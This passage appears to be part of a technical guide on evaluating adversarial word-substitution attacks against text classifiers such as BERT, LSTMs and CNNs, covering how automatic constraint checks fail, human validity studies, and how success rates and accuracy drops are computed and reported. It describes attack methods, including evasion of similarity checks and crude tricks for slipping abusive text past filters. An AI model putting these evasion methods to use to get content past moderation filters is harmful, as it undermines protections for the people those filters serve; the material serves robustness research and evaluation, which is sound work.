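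The near-perfect success on IMDB also depends on how many changes the attack may make. A limit of 15% allows 32 replacements in a 215-word review, and SEP-Attack sets no minimum similarity for the whole text. In one published example, it replaced "engaging" with "implicate" and changed the actors' "good" performances to "adequate" ones.

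## Deciding whether an altered review counts

A changed prediction is an error only if the review still expresses the sentiment it had before the attack. When SEP-Attack changed "good" performances to "adequate" ones, it made the review less favourable, so a classifier should lower its score.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, published these examples of TextFooler's successes against BERT on MR:

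| Original | Altered | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "always watchable yet hardly memorable" | "always watchable yet just memorable" | 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive |
| "a story powerful enough" | "a story pompous enough" | 99.1% positive to 59.2% negative |
| "beautifully articulated portrayals" | "terribly jointed portrayals" | 99.9% positive to 60.3% negative |
| "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | positive to negative |

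A reader could well agree with the new prediction in every case, although "just memorable" is ambiguous. The first three examples come from a random sample of ten attacks in the appendix to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, so such cases can't be very rare.

The same sample includes a review that reads as a complaint even before the attack. It describes how missteps send a "fascinating, riveting story" down "the path of the mundane", yet BERT scored the original as 99.1% positive. TextFooler succeeded by changing the prediction to negative, the label most readers would have given the original. Attacks normally start only from texts where the classifier's prediction matches the dataset's label, so that label is probably wrong too.

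Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four groups and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks one on grammar. Replacing letters with digits breaks a constraint on overlap, which limits how much the altered text may differ from the original, character by character. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the fourth kind of constraint, because a reader may suspect tampering.

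Of these four rules, only the one about meaning helps decide whether a changed prediction is a mistake. Even that rule is stricter than necessary for judging sentiment, since swapping "ride" for "motorbike" changes the meaning but not the reviewer's opinion.

### What the automatic checks let through

Nobody can read every text that an attack tries, so attacks rely on programs to enforce the constraints.

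| Check | How a program computes it | Typical limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | cosine between the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new word | at least 0.5 to 0.9 | synonyms for the wrong sense, wrong forms of the same word |
| Part of speech | a tagger labels both words and compares the labels | same label | any difference in meaning |
| Sentence similarity | cosine between an encoder's vectors for the two texts, often for a 15-word window only | at least 0.7 to 0.98 | antonyms, wrong senses |
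| Grammar | a rule-based checker counts errors before and after | no new errors | most wrong verb forms |
| Share of words changed | changed words divided by all words | at most 10% to 25% | reversals that take one word |

PWWS uses none of these checks.

Some attacks limit the distance between two word vectors instead of the cosine. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, separated by an angle $\theta$, the two are interchangeable:

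$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

The genetic attack allows a squared distance of up to 0.5, which is the same as a cosine of at least 0.75. This is stricter than the released TextFooler program, which requires a cosine of at least 0.5.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether word similarity can separate good substitutes from bad ones. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in a set of news articles and looked up their synonyms in WordNet. For example, in "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a synonym for the right sense of "recommend", while "urge" belongs to another sense. They then measured how well cosine similarity alone separated right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only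 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms.

It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". These forms tend to be closer to the original word than its synonyms are, so raising the threshold removes good substitutes before ungrammatical ones.

Chiang and Lee also classified the substitutions that attacks had actually made. These are their results for an LSTM and a CNN trained to sort news by topic:

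| Attack and target | Right-sense synonym | Wrong-sense synonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, LSTM | 15.7% | 74.5% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| PWWS, CNN | 16.8% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| TextFooler, LSTM | 0.8% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 92.4% |
| TextFooler, CNN | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 92.5% |

With BERT as the target, TextFooler's share of right-sense synonyms was just as low on reviews, at 0.9% on SST-2 and 1.4% on IMDB. Its candidates for "team" in a headline about private spaceflight, the word's 30 nearest neighbours, include "squad" but also "appliance", "computers" and "chore".

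These counts are too strict a test of whether the sentiment survives. WordNet's lists are short, and a word that isn't on them may still suit the review. Chiang and Lee also used a program to decide which sense each word had, and such programs make mistakes. Still, the counts show that attacks described as "synonym substitution" often use words that aren't synonyms.

The sentence check is surprisingly insensitive to words that don't fit their context, though it is meant to catch them. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per article, using one kind of substitute at a time, and measured the similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the similarity by about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, while many attacks set their acceptance threshold at 0.85 or lower. Two newer encoders had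 much the same weakness. An encoder trained on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings was better at spotting antonyms, but still couldn't reliably distinguish substitutes with the right sense from those with the wrong one.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks on the checks. According to Chiang and Lee, these attacks replace words with antonyms while keeping the encoder's similarity score as high as possible. Ordinary attacks can also exploit a check's mistakes, though unintentionally. They try many altered texts and keep one that changes the label and passes the checks, so the final text is more likely to be one that a check passed by mistake. A check that works well on ordinary sentences may therefore work badly on the output of an attack.

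Researchers usually check grammar with LanguageTool, a free rule-based tool. Morris and colleagues ran it on finished attacks and found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make. For example, TextFooler changed "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick", even though it checks parts of speech.

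LanguageTool also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. It found no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers", for example.

### Rules that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues studied how strict the checks must be for people to agree that an altered text keeps its meaning. They started with texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and texts that the genetic attack had altered to fool an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they sampled 100 texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings of each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers saw the original and altered versions side by side and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that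 the changes preserved the meaning.

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". The genetic attack scored lower despite its stricter word rule. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler scored higher because of its sentence check, but the two attacks also had different targets. The workers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer.

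A ready-made form on Mechanical Turk has people rate how similar two texts are, but they tend to call sentences similar when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. Morris and colleagues therefore asked about meaning directly.

To set the word threshold, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They chose a minimum cosine of 0.9. With that in place, they ran the attack at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They settled on 0.98, where the average answer was "agree". They also made the attack reject any text in which LanguageTool found a new error. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches in the same way as TextFooler but succeeds far less often against BERT:

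| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

The other 76% of MR sentences were not necessarily all invalid successes, because strict thresholds reject good substitutes along with bad ones. In the random sample of ten, the new rules blocked an attack that had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film" and moved BERT from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. Many readers would accept that change. Berger and colleagues' count of substitutes also suggests that the attack often had none to try.

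Results for BERT don't directly apply to the older networks either. With the same word threshold and a looser sentence check, Yoo and colleagues' attack still succeeded against an LSTM on more than a third of MR sentences.

Most of the fall in success rate came from the word threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed one check at a time on MR, TFAdjusted's success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word check, 28.7% without the sentence check and 11.6% without the grammar check.

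As expected from Chiang and Lee's word-similarity test, the stricter rules often led TFAdjusted to replace a word with another form of the same word. These replacements made up about 39% of its substitutions against the news LSTM and 42% against the CNN. In one headline, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted". Morris and colleagues report no grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's texts, but the attack had already thrown out every text in which LanguageTool found one.

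Morris and colleagues also showed that TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better. They ran both searches against BERT on MR with identical constraints. Under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of sentences and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. Under the strict constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. However, the genetic search used 42 times as many queries as TextFooler's under the loose constraints and more than 160 times as many under the strict ones.

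### What readers make of altered reviews

Several of the original attack papers include a human check, and most of these checks found few problems. Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Mechanical Turk to judge PWWS. For each classifier, the workers received 100 original IMDB reviews mixed with 100 altered ones. They labelled the sentiment of each review and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified it.

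| Texts | Human accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN set, original | 98% | 99% | 1.80 |
| CNN set, altered | 93% | 22% | 2.50 |
| LSTM set, original | 93% | 86% | 1.70 |
| LSTM set, altered | 88% | 12% | 2.08 |

Human accuracy fell by five points in both sets. With 100 texts in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size, and the true fall could be about twice as large. The altered sets also include some failed attacks, because the CNN still classified 22% of its texts correctly and the LSTM 12%, whereas an evaluator needs to know human accuracy on the successful ones. The texts were full-length reviews in which PWWS typically changed under 4% of the words, so readers had plenty of unchanged text to judge from.

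Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on a harder case, 100 MR sentences with the LSTM as the target. They gave the original and altered sentences to two native English speakers, who labelled the sentiment, rated the grammar and decided whether each altered sentence was similar to its original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Jin and colleagues concluded that people still classified the altered texts correctly and found the grammar acceptable. But two judges are very few, and the similarity question has the weakness that Morris and colleagues describe. Alzantot and colleagues also reported that people correctly classified the texts altered by the genetic attack.

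A much larger study came to a less favourable conclusion. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed more than 3,000 texts to 378 people. The altered texts came from successful attacks on DistilBERT, made with nine TextAttack methods on IMDB, MR and Yelp texts of at most 50 words. In the first part, each person saw five altered texts shuffled with five unrelated originals, labelled the sentiment of each and guessed whether a computer had altered it. In a later part, people saw altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning had been preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

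| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic (a faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

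Readers gave 28.1% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28.1 percentage points.

The differences between attacks are more useful than the average. Readers labelled the sentiment of BAE's texts little better than by guessing, yet they suspected those texts of being altered less often than the texts from most other attacks. BAE uses BERT to choose words that fit the sentence, so a review can read naturally even when the substitution has reversed its opinion. Readers also labelled the swarm attack's texts poorly, which suggests that many of its HowNet substitutes change the sentiment.

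TextFooler did better than PWWS, although Chiang and Lee had found that a far smaller share of its substitutions were true synonyms. TextFooler's rate of 85.9% wasn't significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts. Whether WordNet lists a substitute as a synonym is evidently a poor guide to whether readers still see the same sentiment.

The share of words changed is also a poor guide to whether a review keeps its sentiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether readers chose the original label, though texts with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear. Limiting the perturbation rate therefore helps keep an attack inconspicuous but doesn't ensure that the sentiment stays the same.

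Their suspicion figures call for some caution. They told people in advance that a program had altered some of the texts. They also sampled evenly across different amounts of change, so heavily altered texts may be more common in the study than in an attack's normal output.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' results on grammatical errors in texts shown alone look like the product of a coding mistake. They report that people were less likely to suspect a computer when they saw errors, and that people noticed fewer errors in texts with more changes. They also report the most errors for the attack CLARE when people saw its texts alone, but the fewest new errors when people saw the originals too. For texts shown alone, people were asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar. If somebody counted "yes" as meaning that there were errors, that would explain all of these results.

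The favourable and unfavourable results for PWWS are compatible because the studies used different samples. Ren and colleagues used long reviews and included some failed attacks, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used short texts and only successful attacks. Guo and colleagues' small check of LBA gave a result close to the larger study's average.

### Whether the attacker needs to hide the changes

So far, a good altered text has had to keep its sentiment and look natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind OASIS, dispute the second requirement in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. Someone who wants to get abuse past a filter needs the filter to accept the message and readers to understand it, and strange spelling doesn't prevent either.

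Some researchers consider small changes and fluent text less important to an attacker than fooling the classifier, preserving the text's meaning and using few queries. They think many constraints in this literature are unnecessary for studying security, and that sentiment analysis is the wrong task for studying it.

Their own attack, ROCKET, uses crude tricks such as putting a space inside a word, swapping two letters or adding irrelevant words at the end. On a set of hateful and offensive tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries. PWWS succeeded 9.9% of the time with 107 queries, and TextFooler 10.4% with 78. On one set of spam emails, though, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% of the time.

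Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view for text that has to persuade people. A phishing email in awkward English may get past the filter but fail to fool anyone. Chen and colleagues largely agree, accepting that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Morris and colleagues also say the requirement depends on the situation. For example, people who download a pirated document don't mind alterations as long as they can read it.

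The disagreement is therefore about fluency and concealment. Both sides require the altered text to keep its original meaning. Without that requirement, an evaluator has no reason to call the new prediction wrong. Whether the text must also sound natural depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to measure how well a sentiment classifier handles the different ways customers express the same opinion, "a grates, lanky flick" is irrelevant because no customer would write it. If the aim is to stop people from manipulating a review score that nobody checks by hand, the phrase is a good attack. But such an attacker could also use misspellings, which a test limited to word substitution would miss.

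### How to run a human check

The automatic checks are good enough to discard hopeless candidates during an attack, but an evaluator needs people to judge how many of the successes are real. The following procedure combines the better features of these studies.

1. Draw successful attacks at random, separately for each classifier and attack. With 100 texts, an estimate of 80% valid has a margin of about 8 points either way. With 400 it is about 4 points. To compare an LSTM with a CNN, use reviews that the attack flipped on both where possible, so that the judges see the same originals.
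2. Mix in an equal number of unaltered reviews, and never show a judge both versions of the same review at this stage. The unaltered reviews reveal how often people disagree with the dataset's label when nobody has changed anything.
3. Ask for the sentiment first, before mentioning that a program may have altered the text. Offer "positive", "negative" and "can't tell", because a forced choice hides texts that have become meaningless.
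4. Get at least five judgements per text and report how often the judges agree. Include a few reviews with an obvious sentiment, and discard the answers of anyone who gets those wrong.
5. Show the two versions side by side to a second group, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Don't ask whether the texts are similar.
6. If the attack is supposed to escape notice, ask a third group to guess which texts a computer has altered. Their error rate on unaltered texts is the standard to compare against.
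7. Count a success as valid if most of the first group chose the original label, and publish the valid share beside the raw success rate. If an attack flips 90% of the reviews and 75% of those flips are valid, it has demonstrated real errors on about 68%. A more careful attacker might manage more, because the attack stopped at its first success and never looked for a valid alternative.

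## Computing and reporting the loss of accuracy

The main scores for an attack come from three counts: the number $N$ of test texts, the number $C$ that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and the number $S$ of those $C$ texts that it mislabels after the attack.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives a small example of an attack on an LSTM trained on MR. The attack, DeepWordBug, misspells words instead of replacing them, but the arithmetic is the same. The LSTM got 43 of 200 sentences wrong, which left 157 to attack. The attack changed the prediction on 128 of these and failed on 29.

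| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, $A$ | $C/N$ | 157/200 = 78.5% |
| After-attack accuracy, $A'$ | $(C-S)/N$ | 29/200 = 14.5% |
| Accuracy drop | $A - A' = S/N$ | 128/200 = 64.0 points |
| Attack success rate | $S/C$ | 128/157 = 81.5% |

Some papers also give a relative drop, which is the accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy. It works out to the attack success rate:

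$$\frac{A - A'}{A} = \frac{C/N - (C-S)/N}{C/N} = \frac{S}{C}$$

A reader can therefore calculate the success rate from a paper that gives only the two accuracies. The same formula helps to interpret ambiguous wording. "Reduced accuracy by 64%" may mean a drop of 64 percentage points or a drop of 64% of the original accuracy, which are different results in this example.

The drop can also rank two classifiers differently from the other scores. In Jin and colleagues' IMDB test, TextFooler lowered the CNN's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0% and the LSTM's from 89.8% to 0.3%. The LSTM's drop was larger, at 89.5 points against 89.2, although the attack succeeded slightly more often against the CNN. A classifier can't lose more accuracy than it started with, so when an attack flips nearly every correct prediction, the drop mostly reflects clean accuracy. The same reversal occurs in their MR and Yelp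 results.

### When the formula fails

The relative drop equals the success rate only if both accuracies come from the same texts. On MR, Jin and colleagues' CNN was 79.9% accurate on the full test set and 78.0% accurate on the 1,000 texts they attacked. An attack that never changed a word would leave accuracy on those 1,000 texts at 78.0%. Measured against 79.9%, it would appear to lower accuracy by 1.9 points and to succeed 2.4% of the time. The error matters less for a strong attack. TextFooler lowered accuracy to 2.8%, so using 79.9% instead of 78.0% changes its success rate only from 96.4% to 96.5%.

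The formula also requires that the attack leave misclassified texts unchanged. A list of replacement rules, applied to a whole test set without querying the classifier, alters those texts too, and the classifier then gets some of them right by accident. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 reviews right, and the rules make it misclassify 400 of those but also correct 40 of the 200 original errors. The success rate is 50%, but the after-attack accuracy is 44%, a relative drop of 45%. The two figures match if a review counts as surviving only when the classifier gets both the original and the altered version right.

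Some evaluators, including Alzantot and colleagues, sample only from correctly classified texts. Accuracy on that sample is 100% before the attack, so accuracy after the attack is 100% minus the success rate. Multiplying this by the clean accuracy on the full test set makes it comparable with papers that sample from all texts. Alzantot and colleagues' attack succeeded on 97% of reviews, which leaves 3% accuracy on the sample. Their LSTM had 90% clean accuracy, so the comparable after-attack accuracy is about 2.7%. This is approximate because they attacked only short reviews, on which the LSTM's clean accuracy may have been different.

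The definition of an attempt can vary. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* divides successful attacks by "total number of adversarial attempts" but does not specify whether a text the classifier already got wrong counts as an attempt. It is also unclear whether SEP-Attack, which submits ten versions of each review, makes one attempt per review or ten. Counting reviews gives a much higher success rate than counting submissions.

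### The PWWS results on IMDB

In 2019, Ren and colleagues compared five attacks on the same CNN and LSTM, all using synonyms from WordNet. Their results still show how much a summary depends on the choice of score. The CNN's clean accuracy was 86.55% and the LSTM's was 84.86%.

| Attack | CNN after attack | LSTM after attack | CNN drop | LSTM drop | Difference in drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 45.36% | 37.79% | 41.19 | 47.07 | 5.88 |
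| Gradient | 37.43% | 14.57% | 49.12 | 70.29 | 21.17 |
| Words in reading order | 10.00% | 3.57% | 76.55 | 81.29 | 4.74 |
| Words by saliency | 9.64% | 3.93% | 76.91 | 80.93 | 4.02 |
| PWWS | 5.50% | 2.00% | 81.05 | 82.86 | 1.81 |
| Mean of the five | 21.59% | 12.37% | 64.96 | 72.49 | 7.52 |

With PWWS alone, the LSTM lost 1.8 points more than the CNN. Averaged over all five attacks, it lost 7.5 points more. PWWS leaves both networks close to zero accuracy, where their drops can't differ by much, while the weaker attacks allow a larger difference. Over half of the difference in the averages comes from the gradient attack. Without it, the mean drop would be 73.0 points for the LSTM and 68.9 for the CNN, a difference of 4.1.

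Averaging the loss of accuracy across all five attacks combines attackers with different access to the classifier. The gradient attack uses the classifier's internal weights to estimate the effect of each synonym, while the other four attacks are black-box. The average doesn't describe the risk from any one of these attackers, which is a good reason to leave it out.

The success rates for PWWS are 93.6% against the CNN and 97.6% against the LSTM, a difference of 4.0 points. This is more than twice the difference between the drops in accuracy because the CNN started with the higher clean accuracy.

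In summarizing their results, Ren and colleagues mistakenly write that PWWS reduced accuracy on IMDB "by an average of 81.05%". That is the drop for the CNN alone; the mean for the two networks is 81.96 points. Their averages for the other two datasets, which are topic-classification datasets, do cover both networks. Their introduction also gives a largest reduction of 84.03%, which matches no row in their results, where the largest drop is 82.86 points, for the LSTM.

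### Combining several attacks

An evaluator who has run several attacks can average their results, report the result of the strongest attack, or take the worst result on each text. The last is the strictest, because it counts a text as correct only if the classifier correctly labels the original and every attacked version.

Here is an invented test with ten reviews and three attacks. The classifier gets nine of the reviews right to begin with.

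| Review | Before | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
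| 8 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 9 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 20% |

The mean after-attack accuracy is 50%, and the strongest attack, X, reduces accuracy to 40%. The worst-case accuracy is 20%, lower than under any single attack, because Y flips review 6 and Z flips review 7, both of which X fails to flip.

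In symbols, let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the classifier gets text $i$ right both before and after attack $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $m$ attacks, the three summaries are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ij}, \qquad \text{strongest} = \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j r_{ij}$$

Worst-case accuracy is never higher than accuracy under the strongest attack, which is never higher than the mean accuracy across attacks. The worst case is much lower than accuracy under the strongest attack when the attacks succeed on different texts, as the label-only attacks in the OASIS tests often did.

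The mean is a flawed measure of robustness because adding a weak attack raises it. If the example included a fourth attack that never flips a prediction, the mean would rise from 50% to 60%, although the classifier would be as vulnerable as before. The worst case would stay at 20%. The mean is still useful for describing how a classifier performs against a fixed set of attacks, but only if everyone uses the same set.

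Measuring worst-case accuracy over three attacks with 1,000 queries each gives the attacker 3,000 queries in total, so a single attack used for comparison should also get 3,000. Adding an attack can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, so two classifiers should be tested with the same attacks, and with the same number of repeated runs for any attack that makes random choices.

Calculating the worst case over several attacks requires each attack's result for every text, which papers rarely publish. Ren and colleagues' totals show only that worst-case accuracy over the five attacks lies between 0% and 5.50% for the CNN and between 0% and 2.00% for the LSTM. SecML-Torch, a general toolkit for attacking machine-learning models, has functions in its *secmlt.metrics* package that compute the accuracy remaining after multiple attack runs and the runs' worst-case success rate.

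### Words changed, similarity and queries

If a successful attack on text $i$ changes $d_i$ of its $n_i$ words, the usual perturbation rate is the mean share over the $S$ successes:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

Ren and colleagues instead divide all the replaced words by all the words in the original texts:

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The two formulas can give very different results when review lengths vary. If an attack changes 2 words in a 10-word review and 4 in a 190-word review, the first formula gives 11.1% and the second gives 3.0%, because the long review contains 190 of the 200 words.

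Similarity works like the first formula. If $e(x)$ is the vector that a sentence encoder gives to text $x$, and $x_i'$ is the altered version of $x_i$, mean similarity is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\cos\big(e(x_i),\, e(x_i')\big)$$

Both averages cover only successful attacks, which makes weak attacks look better than they are. Chen and colleagues report that, against a CNN trained on Yelp, VIWHard changed 2.4% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 3.7%, but VIWHard succeeded on only 18.6% of the reviews, compared with 81.4% for HQA-Attack. The reviews on which a weak attack succeeds tend to be those where replacing a word or two is enough to change the classification. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for the low perturbation rates of simplified versions of OASIS.

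One fix is to compare the two attacks only on texts that both flipped. Another is to plot the success rate against the share of words that an attack may change, as Chen and colleagues do for limits from 3% to 12%. The second approach includes the hard texts, because a text that an attack never flips counts as a failure at every limit.

Singh and colleagues define perturbation differently, as a mean over the whole test set. If that mean counts texts without a successful attack as zero, the rates among successful attacks are higher. On MR, GAversary flipped the CNN's prediction for about 71% of all sentences, and BAE did so for about 49%. Their perturbation rates of 21.4% and 12.9% would then rise to about 30% and 26% among successes, and GAversary would no longer look much more intrusive than BAE. But GAversary runs inside TextAttack, and the published rates may well be TextAttack's averages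 over successes. The printed formulas are too unreliable to show which average was used, since the one for accuracy counts true negatives twice and leaves out false negatives, and the one for mean similarity adds up the scores without dividing by the number of texts.

Limits on the number of changes also need a rounding rule. The code for TextAttack's *max words perturbed* limit rounds up, so a 10% limit allows two changes in a 12-word sentence, or 16.7% of the words, while Chen and colleagues' rule allows one. On sentences as short as those in SST-2, this difference could change the success rate considerably.

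For queries, the natural average runs over all $C$ attacked texts, with $q_i$ queries on text $i$:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} q_i$$

Many papers average over successes instead, which leaves out the queries used on failed attacks. Suppose an attack flips 50 of 100 reviews with 200 queries each and uses its full budget of 1,000 on each of the others. The average is 200 queries over the successes and 600 over all attacked texts. An attacker who wants one flipped review and doesn't know in advance which ones are easy would need 1,200 queries on average.

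### Attacks that run out of time

If an attack reaches its query limit, the text may still be vulnerable. The evaluator has to decide whether to count that text as a failed attack or leave it out, and the choice can change the success rate a lot. Suppose an attack on 900 correctly classified reviews flips 600, fails on 200 after trying everything, and runs out of queries on 100. The success rate is 66.7% if the unfinished attacks count as failures and 75.0% if they are left out.

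Counting reviews on which the attack runs out of queries as failed attacks is better than excluding them, provided that the query limit is reported beside the result. The score then measures how many reviews the attack can flip within that limit. Excluding them removes mostly long reviews, which take more queries to attack, so the remaining reviews no longer represent the sample the evaluator drew.

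A time limit is worse than a query limit because its effect depends on the computer. In *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), the particle-swarm attack on BERT took 102 seconds per SST-2 text with one process and 52 seconds with two. Under a one-minute limit, many attacks that finish with two processes would time out with one. Running time is still worth reporting, but it shouldn't determine which attacks count.

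### How much a score can vary by chance

A test on 1,000 reviews gives an estimate, and another 1,000 reviews would give a slightly different one. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen texts has some property, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Score | Margin with 500 texts | Margin with 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±4.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 20% or 80% | ±3.5 | ±2.5 |
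| 10% or 90% | ±2.6 | ±1.9 |
| 5% or 95% | ±1.9 | ±1.4 |

Doubling the number of texts reduces the margin by only about 30%. For clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy and the accuracy drop, $n$ is $N$, the number of test texts. For the success rate, $n$ is $C$, the number of texts the classifier got right. In the LSTM example at the start of this section, the success rate of 81.5% is based on 157 sentences and has a margin of 6.1 points.

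The drop is the share of texts that the attack flipped, so it needs only one interval, calculated with the same formula and $p = S/N$. In the LSTM example, the drop is 64.0 points with a margin of 6.7. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different texts would give a margin of 7.5, which is too wide.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. For the CNN that TextFooler reduced to 0.0% on 1,000 IMDB reviews, it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval handles such cases better:

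$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval is 0% to 0.38% for the CNN and 0.10% to 0.88% for the LSTM, whose measured accuracy was 0.3%. Checking whether two classifiers' intervals overlap isn't enough to judge whether they really differ, especially when both were tested on the same reviews.

These intervals account only for variation in which texts were sampled, not for random choices made by the attack or during the network's training. Chen and colleagues average each result over three runs, which reduces the noise from the attack's random choices. But if the runs use the same 1,000 texts, the margin of error from sampling should still be calculated for 1,000 texts, not 3,000.

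### Checking a published sample size

A share of $n$ texts has to be a whole number divided by $n$, so a reader can sometimes tell from the decimals whether the stated sample size is right.

Ren and colleagues write that they generated 2,000 altered texts with each attack. With 2,000 texts, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.05, but the CNN's 45.36% isn't. All ten after-attack accuracies in their IMDB results fit a sample of 1,400 (for the CNN, 635, 524, 140, 135 and 77 correct reviews). The LSTM's clean accuracy also fits, but the CNN's 86.55% doesn't, because the nearest possible values are 86.50% and 86.57%. The CNN's clean accuracy therefore probably comes from a different set of reviews than its after-attack accuracies. This has little effect on the result for PWWS. If the CNN's clean accuracy on the attacked reviews were two points higher or lower, the success rate would still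 be between 93.5% and 93.8%.

The 100 reviews in the CNN's half of the human check don't match the main test either. The CNN got 22 of them right after PWWS, while the main test's 5.5% accuracy would give five or six. The CNN's clean accuracy on these reviews was also unusually high. They can't be an ordinary random sample from the main test, so combining the two sets of results would be a mistake.

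The same check raises a more serious doubt about the OASIS results. Chen and colleagues report using 1,000 texts per test. Yet all fourteen success rates for single label-only attacks on Yelp, seven against the CNN and seven against the LSTM, fit a sample of 86 correctly classified reviews. For example, 81.4% is 70 out of 86 and 18.6% is 16 out of 86. The seven success rates against the CNN on SST-2 all fit a sample of 85. Samples of several hundred texts would be extremely unlikely to produce these figures by chance, so each test of a single attack probably used about 100 texts.

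If so, the margin of error is about 8 points for HQA-Attack's 81.4% on Yelp and about 10 for its 36.5% on SST-2. OASIS's 3.8-point lead over HQA-Attack against the Yelp CNN would then mean very little. OASIS's success rates on Yelp also don't correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 86 reviews, so it may have been tested on a different sample from the attacks it was compared with.

### What TextAttack and OpenAttack print

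While an attack runs, TextAttack shows the number of successful attacks, failed attacks and texts skipped because the classifier got the original wrong, along with the total. These counts are enough to calculate every score in the first table, since $C$ is the successes plus the failures and $N$ is the total. In the LSTM example, TextAttack also reports the average share of words changed (15.5%), the average number of queries (32.7) and the average length of all 200 sentences (19.0 words). The documentation gives the first two averages for "the 157 successful attacks", but 157 sentences were attacked and only 128 of those attacks succeeded, so it is unclear which group each average covers.

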